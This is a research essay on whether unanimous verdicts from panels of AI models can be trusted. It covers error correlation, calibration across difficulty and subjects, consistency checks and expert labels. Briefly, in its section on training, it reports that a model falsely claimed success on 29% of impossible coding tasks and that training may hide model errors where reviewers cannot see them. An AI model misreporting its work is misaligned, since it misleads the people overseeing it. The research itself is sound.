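The formula given earlier, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts the average error correlation among n models into an effective number of votes. In a second task, the nine judges chose the better of two chatbot replies. Their average correlation was 0.44, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 AI judges, some of which used the same model with different prompts. Their correlation was 0.36, so they counted as about 2.6 votes.

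Adding more judges of the same kind to the nine could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. Telling the judges to reason step by step didn't help either, and in the sentence experiment it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

The effective number is a reason not to count nine votes as nine pieces of evidence, but it can't replace a calibration curve. It depends on the mix of questions. Nine models like the two in the pooling example would count as 2.4 votes on the mixed set but as nine independent votes on the hard questions alone. The effective number also doesn't give the probability that a unanimous answer is right. On the sentence pairs, the nine judges were right in 90.9% of the 319 cases where they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. If their errors had been independent, more than 99.9% of the unanimous answers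 would have been right.

Judges can fail together without making the same error. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and they gave the same wrong label on 29 of those. If each had chosen at random between the two wrong labels, the chance of all nine matching on a pair would have been 1 in 256. But some of these errors may reflect a different idea of what counts as a contradiction, since the correct label was the majority view of the 100 people. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs came from choosing "contradiction" too readily.

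### Why pairwise correlation can't determine the all-wrong rate

Chen proved that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong together, and the range of possible rates can be wide. Suppose three models answer 100 yes/no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on eight, so every pairwise correlation is 0.25. All three could still be wrong together on anywhere from zero to eight questions. If there are no such questions, the panel's unanimous answers are always right, but if there are eight, the models agree on 56 right answers and eight wrong ones, so 12.5% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

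This is because three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven unknowns. The error rates give three equations and the pairwise correlations give three more, so one unknown is left undetermined. The gap grows quickly as models are added. For 67 models, error rates and correlations give 2,278 equations, but there are 2⁶⁷ − 1 unknowns.

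Chen tested how well correlations between pairs of models predict how often a whole group fails together. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers answered 330 problems from MATH-500, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model with one shared factor, fitted to the average pairwise correlation, predicted only 2.1%. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%. The one-factor prediction was accurate for random pairs of models but fell steadily further short as group size increased.

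Chen attributes this to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 3% of questions, and each model errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two models will both be wrong on about 4% of questions, while ten models, or a thousand, will all be wrong on about 3%. A statistical model that assumes shared difficulty varies smoothly across questions wrongly predicts that this rate will keep falling towards zero as more models are added.

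The mathematics is sound, but the 5.2% figure is probably too high. In *LLMs as a Jury*, 12 attempts by one model, Qwen3-235B, included a correct answer to all but seven of the 500 MATH-500 problems (98.6%). Qwen must therefore have solved at least ten of Chen's 17 problems at least once. It would be surprising if none of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could do the same. Chen's grading program compared answers automatically, and a correct answer in a form that it didn't recognise would count as an error for every model, making it look as if they had all failed the question.

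Chen's other tests don't show that the all-wrong rate always rises with difficulty. On a set of only the hardest MATH problems, all 67 models failed the same 13 of 298, or 4.4%. For 18 models on difficult programming problems, the rate was 7.9%, but that was only five of 63 problems.

Question format had a clearer effect. As described earlier, removing the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions raised the all-wrong rate from zero to 12.7%, though the content of the questions stayed the same. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 22%, and AI judges graded the free responses. Still, an all-wrong rate from a multiple-choice test is a poor estimate for open questions, even on the same subject.

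### Whether mixing model families helps

If companies train their models differently, a panel of models from several companies should share fewer errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. They read each model's judgements with mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and with logistic regression probes.

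| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. Some families had only one model, and those models were less accurate than average, which put the mixed pairs at a disadvantage. Without these models, the rate was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs with logistic probes, and the one-point gain with mass-mean probes remained.

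The small gain follows from the formula for shared error. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 means that both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model would learn far more by measuring the pair than by checking who made the second model.

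Results for outputs are similar. Among the nine judges, the average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies. In *SynthAVE* the difference was larger, 0.53 against 0.34, probably because many of its same-family judges were the same model given different prompts.

Choosing a model with a different architecture may reduce similarity more than choosing one from a different company. Nearly all large language models are transformers, but Goel and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned version of Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. Its similarity to comparable Llama and Mistral models was about 0.06, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the Falcon transformer. Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not increase diversity much, because the two Falcon models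 still had a similarity of 0.11. Their figures seem more encouraging than that, though one Mamba model is very little evidence.

### Tests on harder questions

The most direct test of whether reliability carries over from easy to hard questions used the confidence of single models rather than agreement among several. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set confidence thresholds for three small models, aiming for no more than 10% of accepted answers to science questions to be wrong. When the calibration and test questions had the same mix of difficulty, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials. When hard questions made up a third of the calibration set but half of the test set, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15% to 47% of trials, depending on the model.

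The test used each model's own confidence to decide which questions were hard, which might have built in the failure. But sorting the questions by another model's confidence still produced failures in 31% to 39% of trials. In the first version of the test, the three models' average error rates were 5.1%, 8.6% and 9.9%, so this modest change in the mix of questions left one model with almost no safety margin, though the result was not disastrous. A larger change, setting thresholds on easy questions and using them on hard ones, raised the error rate to 23.3%.

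Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty nearly eliminated the failures for two of the three models. This supports fitting separate curves for easy and hard questions, as in the invented set of 1,000. This method works only if some resolved questions are as hard as the target claims.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) seems more encouraging. Corrections to a model's confidence based on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved its calibration on GSMHard, a harder version, but corrections based on GSMHard usually made calibration on GSM8K worse.

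The asymmetry makes more sense if overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people show this pattern, called the hard-easy effect. Suppose a model always reports 95% confidence but is right on 90% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. A correction from the easy questions lowers its confidence to 90%, which only reduces its overconfidence on hard questions from 25 points to 20. A correction from the hard questions lowers it to 70%, which leaves the model 20 points underconfident on easy questions, where it had been 5 points overconfident.

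Panels haven't had an equivalent test, but the results in *LLMs as a Jury* allow a rough one. Its four models were wrong on 0.5% of their unanimous answers to MATH-500. At that rate, about two of their 360 unanimous answers to the harder OlympiadBench would have been wrong, but 27 were. The error rate was 16 times as high, even though both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. Difficulty alone doesn't determine the error rate, since none of the 16 unanimous answers on AIME, which is also hard, were wrong.

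*Unanimously Wrong* showed that the reliability of a single model's agreement with itself on medical exam questions can be an extremely poor guide to its reliability on expert-level questions.

### Tests on new subjects

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that a Llama model was more accurate and more confident in some subjects than in others. According to the paper, pooling the subjects would hide poor calibration in the hard ones, because the easy ones would dominate the average.

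Thresholds transferred between datasets can also be too cautious. In the study that set thresholds for science questions, thresholds from the harder MMLU-Pro led one model to answer only 29% of the science questions and the other two to answer none. The first model could answer 70% with thresholds from 500 of the science questions, but only 42% when those 500 were added to the old calibration set. When enough new calibration questions are available, keeping the old ones can therefore reduce how many questions a model answers.

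Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the signs of a shared error carry over to new data. They trained a classifier, the false-agreement detector, on the activations of two models. The detector took claims that both models had accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. They scored its rankings by AUROC, which studies of disagreement also use for confidence scores. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

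With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on held-out claims from the dataset it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, the score fell to 0.64. With logistic probes, it fell from 0.73 to 0.66. These scores are averages, and the results varied widely. The transferred detector scored 0.83 on film reviews, but on a test of common misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 36% of claims picked at random. With mass-mean probes, it did worse than guessing in about one in six combinations of model pair and dataset. The lowest score was 0.11, which means the ranking was nearly reversed.

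The researchers also retrained the probes on the four datasets, so the drop may come partly from worse probes. A simpler score flagged claims on which at least one probe was close to undecided, without using any learned pattern of shared error. It scored 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. For someone with no answers in a new subject, the models' uncertainty was therefore a better guide than a detector trained elsewhere.

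### The missing tests

None of these studies fitted a panel's agreement curve on easier questions and scored it on harder ones, or fitted one to forecasts a few weeks ahead and scored it on forecasts several years ahead. None followed the same panel through successive versions of its models. These tests are most needed for step five of the proposal, which applies a curve from questions that resolve soon to claims that may be much harder and further in the future.

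Researchers could use existing data to test whether the curve carries over from easier questions to harder ones. The two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analysed contain individual answers from hundreds of models. Researchers could choose a panel of five, use models outside the panel to rate each question's difficulty, fit the curve on the easiest four-fifths of the questions and test it on the hardest fifth. If the curve gave unanimous answers a 90% chance of being right and the true figure was 80%, about 85 unanimous answers to hard questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. Human ratings would help check the difficulty ratings, because the outside models may share the panel's weaknesses.

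Researchers could also test across time horizons without waiting years. Open-weight models whose training data ended in 2023 can forecast events in early 2024 and in autumn 2026, all of which have now resolved. The models would need to work without web access. The questions should come from lists written in 2023, because anyone writing them now knows which events turned out to matter. The results would describe old models but would show whether agreement becomes less informative as forecasts reach further ahead.

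### What changes a panel over time

A curve describes one panel at one time, even if it transfers well to harder questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives some idea of how well a confidence measure works after a single model changes. It trained a companion program to estimate whether the model's answers were right, then moved the program between earlier and later stages of the model's training. The AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 to 12 percentage points. Transfer to versions trained by other methods was less consistent. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that applying one model's correction to another could severely worsen calibration.

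New model versions can change both accuracy and error correlation. Suppose two models improve from 80% to 90% accuracy on yes/no questions, while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. When they agree, they are now right 94% of the time, up from 89%, so the old calibration curve underestimates their reliability. But the second model now disagrees with only 45% of the first one's mistakes, down from 56%. The trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues describe could therefore make agreement more trustworthy overall while making the remaining errors harder to find. If people respond to better models by asking harder questions, even the overall gain may disappear.

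Shared training data can change several models' answers at once. Suppose three of the five models answer that the solvent is safe, and then a flawed review supporting that answer becomes widely cited. If the next version of every model learns from the review, the vote may become unanimous. Under the old curve, the unanimous vote would count as much stronger evidence, even though the models would have gained only one new, flawed source.

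Models also learn from one another's outputs. Goel and colleagues trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the teachers), across 15 two-answer tasks. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' average of 79.2%. The study also looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on true labels instead. The student got 28% of these wrong. Some of those errors were probably chance, since changing the training sample alone altered about 10% of answers. The rest suggest that students learn some of their teachers' mistakes, though far from all. In a panel that includes both a teacher and its student, a mistake passed from one to the other would count as two votes.

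AI judges could spread errors less directly. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If several companies use similar judges to reward their models during training, the models may start to make more of the same mistakes. Training on consensus can have a similar effect, as in the chart experiment, where a model agreed with itself more often as its accuracy fell.

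For these reasons, a panel needs new resolved questions whenever one of its members changes. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% when the panel is unanimous takes about 85 unanimous answers, or about 140 resolved questions if the panel is unanimous 60% of the time. Reusing the old questions would be easier, but their answers may be in the new version's training data. A panel whose models change every few months would also have little time to collect forecasts that take a year to resolve, so its curve would have to rely mostly on short-term questions.

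## Why questions that resolve differ from questions that never will

Waiting longer helps only with questions that will eventually have an answer. Some will resolve with time, such as whether a regulator will restrict the solvent by the end of 2028. Others could resolve if someone paid for a test. A laboratory could find out within weeks whether a certain dose of the solvent kills human liver cells in a dish, but nobody has ordered the test.

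The other questions cannot resolve. Nobody can observe how many workers would have stayed healthy if a factory had stopped using the solvent in 1990, because the factory kept using it. Whether cheaper paint justifies a small risk to workers is partly a question about values, which measurement cannot settle. The original claim, about thirty years of exposure, would take thirty years to test even if an ethics committee allowed the experiment.

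If a question could resolve but hasn't yet, the organisers can pay to test it and then use it for calibration. Testing a random sample of such questions lets them estimate the panel's reliability on all of them, with ordinary sampling error. Claims that cannot resolve can't be tested on any budget, so the organisers have to assume that the panel's reliability on tested questions carries over to them.

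### The argument for carrying reliability over

The argument behind step five of the proposal can be set out like this:

1. On resolved questions, the panel's unanimous answers were right 90% of the time.
2. The unresolvable claims are no harder or vaguer than those questions.
3. Training has made the models as good at judging unresolvable claims as at answering questions that resolve.
4. The text the models learned from is as accurate about unresolvable claims as about questions that resolve.
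5. So about 90% of the panel's unanimous answers to unresolvable claims are right.

Premise 1 is a measurement, but it leaves out questions that organisers cancel for turning out to be ambiguous, and the panel may have done worse on those. Organisers can meet this objection by publishing the cancelled questions with the panel's answers.

The objection to premise 2 is that people choose forecasting questions because they are clear and near-term. A question writer needs a date and a rule for deciding the outcome, and many important claims have neither. One reply is that organisers can match the calibration questions to the target claims on subject, difficulty and style. Randomised trials provide a fairly close match for counterfactual claims, because the untreated group shows what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without treatment. They are a poor match for claims about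 single historical events. Matching doesn't help with claims about values until someone explains what it would mean for the panel to be right.

Defenders can also point out that some resolved questions once looked unanswerable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and about 25 years later scientists began to determine it from their light. A calibration set could include questions that experts had called hopeless. But these would still be a selected group, like the conjectures that mathematicians and AI systems have settled, because somebody found a method for answering each of them.

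Premise 3 is doubtful because companies can train models more heavily where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, people or other models have to judge the answers, so training rewards whatever they approve of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but its reasoning applies to any claim that is hard to check. If reviewers at several companies miss the same mistakes, the companies' models will probably share them, and unanimous answers to uncheckable claims will be wrong more often than the curve predicts.

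Models may also answer when they should report that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. If a panel responded to an unanswerable question the same way, it would still produce votes, and the curve would convert them into a probability.

The reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks can carry over, since weighing evidence carefully is useful in both settings. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the two leading approaches to hard-to-check work, but note that researchers would have to predict how well the skills carry over, because they cannot measure performance on the work itself. Researchers could partly test this with questions from small fields that companies are unlikely to have used for training with checked answers. If a curve fitted to mathematics also held for those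 questions, the objection would be weaker.

The objection to premise 4 is that when a test refutes a popular belief, textbooks change, but if no test is possible, the belief survives in the written record and people copy it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists widely accepted the idea without good evidence until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

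Suppose textbooks are at first wrong about 20% of testable claims and 20% of untestable ones. Tests then correct three-quarters of the errors about testable claims, leaving 5% wrong. Models that all repeat the textbooks will agree on every claim, but they will be right about 95% of the testable claims and 80% of the untestable ones. A calibration curve based on the testable claims would therefore overstate the models' accuracy on the untestable ones by 15 points, even if the two sets matched perfectly in subject, difficulty and style.

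Asking a panel of models to predict an experiment before anyone has run it partly answers this objection, because the panel has no corrected result to copy. But earlier tests in the same field will already have removed many of the errors that could have misled the panel, so the best calibration questions come from fields where tests have been rare.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models agree less when they don't know the answer. On their benchmarks, different models' answers were consistently correlated with one another, but their correlation with the truth varied sharply between benchmarks. The models were also better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying what was true.

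Matching therefore addresses the objection about selection better than the objections about training and the written record. Organisers can see whether a question is vague or distant, but usually not how a company trained its model or which widely repeated beliefs would have failed if anyone could have tested them.

### What follows without assuming similarity

Suppose a panel has judged a large collection of claims. Of these, 60% resolve, and the consensus is right on 90% of those. The resolved claims contribute 0.6 × 90% = 54 percentage points to the panel's overall accuracy. The other 40% of claims could contribute anything from 0 to 40 points, so overall accuracy lies anywhere from 54% to 94%. In general, if a share r of the claims resolves and the consensus is right on a share a of those, then

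ra ≤ overall accuracy ≤ ra + (1 − r).

Only an assumption about the unresolved claims, or some answers to them, can narrow this range.

| Assumption about the unresolved 40% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54–94% |
| The consensus is right at least half the time | 74–94% |
| Its error rate is at most three times as high as on resolved claims | 82–94% |
| It is exactly as accurate as on resolved claims | 90% |

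Even the assumption that the consensus is right at least half the time can fail, as it did for the expert-level yes/no questions on which models scored far below chance. Step five relies on the assumption in the last row.

Paying for answers narrows the range of possible accuracy without any assumption. Suppose 25% of all claims could resolve if someone paid to check them, and 15% cannot resolve at all. The organisers check a random sample of the first group and find that the consensus is right on 80%. That group contributes 20 points to overall accuracy and the remaining 60% of claims contribute 54, so overall accuracy is now between 74% and 89%, give or take the sampling error. The range is still 15 points wide because 15% of the claims cannot resolve.

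### Checking forecasts against one another

Contradictions can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. The lower limit on shared errors described earlier relied on this. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used contradictions to test models on tasks where people cannot judge whether a decision is correct. They found a chess program that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible.

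In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They started with 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 based on news articles, all of which resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. A program combined these into sets of logically related questions. For example, the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The forecasters answered each question without seeing the related ones.

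One of their two measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and gives its opposite probability q, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The violation is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a violation of 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057, because errors near 0% or 100% cost more in a bet.

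The table shows the correlation, across forecasters, between average inconsistency and later Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Each range spans the correlations for the two measures of inconsistency.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Conditional probability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
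| Both events happen | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 to 0.24 | −0.31 to −0.24 |

Consistency predicted accuracy, but the correlations come from only eight models, each tested with and without instructions to reason step by step. Some of the resulting forecasters were excluded because they did worse than always saying 50%. With a dozen forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. Some of the relationship also arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions, so the combined checks gave somewhat more information than an ordinary benchmark.

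Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to do better on certain checks for contradictions. The forecasts improved on those checks, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing about the questions can pass several of the checks perfectly by always answering 50%.

Newer systems rarely break the simple rules, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026), so the company looks for forecasts that are logically possible but absurd together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia did invade such a country, it would almost certainly be Austria. An AI reviewer finds such combinations and adjusts the forecasts. The average size of the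 adjustments measures the agent's inconsistency.

Nine agents answered 1,430 questions whose outcomes the company already knew. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The reviewer moved the most accurate agent's forecasts by 0.96 percentage points per question and the least accurate agent's by 2.04. All nine agents had better Brier scores after the adjustments, but the largest gain was only 0.0031, and five of the nine gains could have been due to chance.

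These results are encouraging, though FutureSearch is evaluating its own method and several of the agents use closely related models. The score may also partly measure how much an agent's view of the world resembles the reviewer's. If the reviewer and an agent share a mistake, the reviewer won't notice it.

A shared misconception can make models' forecasts consistent and wrong. FutureSearch argues that this combination is difficult to produce, because the individual forecasts would all have to be reasonable and yet miss in a coordinated way. But if five models all trust the same flawed rat study of the solvent, they will give compatible answers about higher doses, shorter exposures and related chemicals.

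Both studies also compare forecasters with one another, but a person with a unanimous vote on the solvent needs to know about one particular claim. Nobody has shown that a panel's unanimous answers are right more often when its answers to related questions are consistent. Researchers could test this on the 1,242 resolved questions that Paleka and colleagues used, by checking whether unanimous forecasts with small consistency violations were more accurate than those with large ones. The same team has also published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers will be able to test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

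### Expert judgement as an answer key

When no event will settle a question, researchers often use expert opinion as the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

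The experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's choice between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68%, counting only choices that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements came from misreadings. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

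For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. They based this on a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, checking whether these scores ranked the two proposals the same way. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

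The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%.

Even a judge who always picked the better proposal would not score 100% on this test, because the experts' labels are sometimes wrong. If two experts each identify the better proposal with the same probability, and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. The perfect judge would then match the labels only about 87% of the time. If the experts share mistakes, the labels are less accurate than this, and we can't tell by how much from their agreement alone. Panels of experts have the same problem as panels of models.

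The comparison between people and models also needs care, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same prompt. On same-prompt pairs, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal fitted the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A panel of models that did this would often agree on the wrong proposal.

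Models do much better at research when a measured result can show who is right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts worked on eight numerically scored AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten faults in models, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers.

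The objection about training predicts this contrast, but there are other explanations. Designing an experiment and then learning from its result is a different skill from comparing two written plans. The models may also have judged some of the proposals better than the experts did. Nobody can tell without results from the proposed projects.

A calibration curve fitted to expert labels would therefore give the probability that experts agree with the panel. For the solvent claim, that probability is useful to the extent that toxicologists' opinions are reliable, and their reliability is hard to measure for effects that take thirty years to appear.

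### Questions that stand in for the real one

Researchers can sometimes replace a question that won't resolve with a related one that will. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the scientific literature as it stood in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

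The published work provides an answer without a panel of judges, but it shows what researchers chose to do, and everyone may have overlooked the best idea. A similar stand-in for the solvent question is whether a regulator will classify it as toxic to the liver by 2030. A panel could predict that very well by learning how regulators behave, so a curve fitted to such predictions would measure how well the panel understands regulators.

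These substitutes can all depend on the same evidence, so combining several of them is less reassuring than it seems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that individually sound findings can support a badly wrong conclusion if people ignore what the findings have in common. Suppose the solvent claim starts at even odds. The panel's agreement multiplies the odds by 9, its consistency on related questions by 2, and a favourable expert opinion by 3. If these three signals were independent, the odds would be 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if the models and the experts all rely on the same rat studies, the probability cannot be higher than those studies justify.
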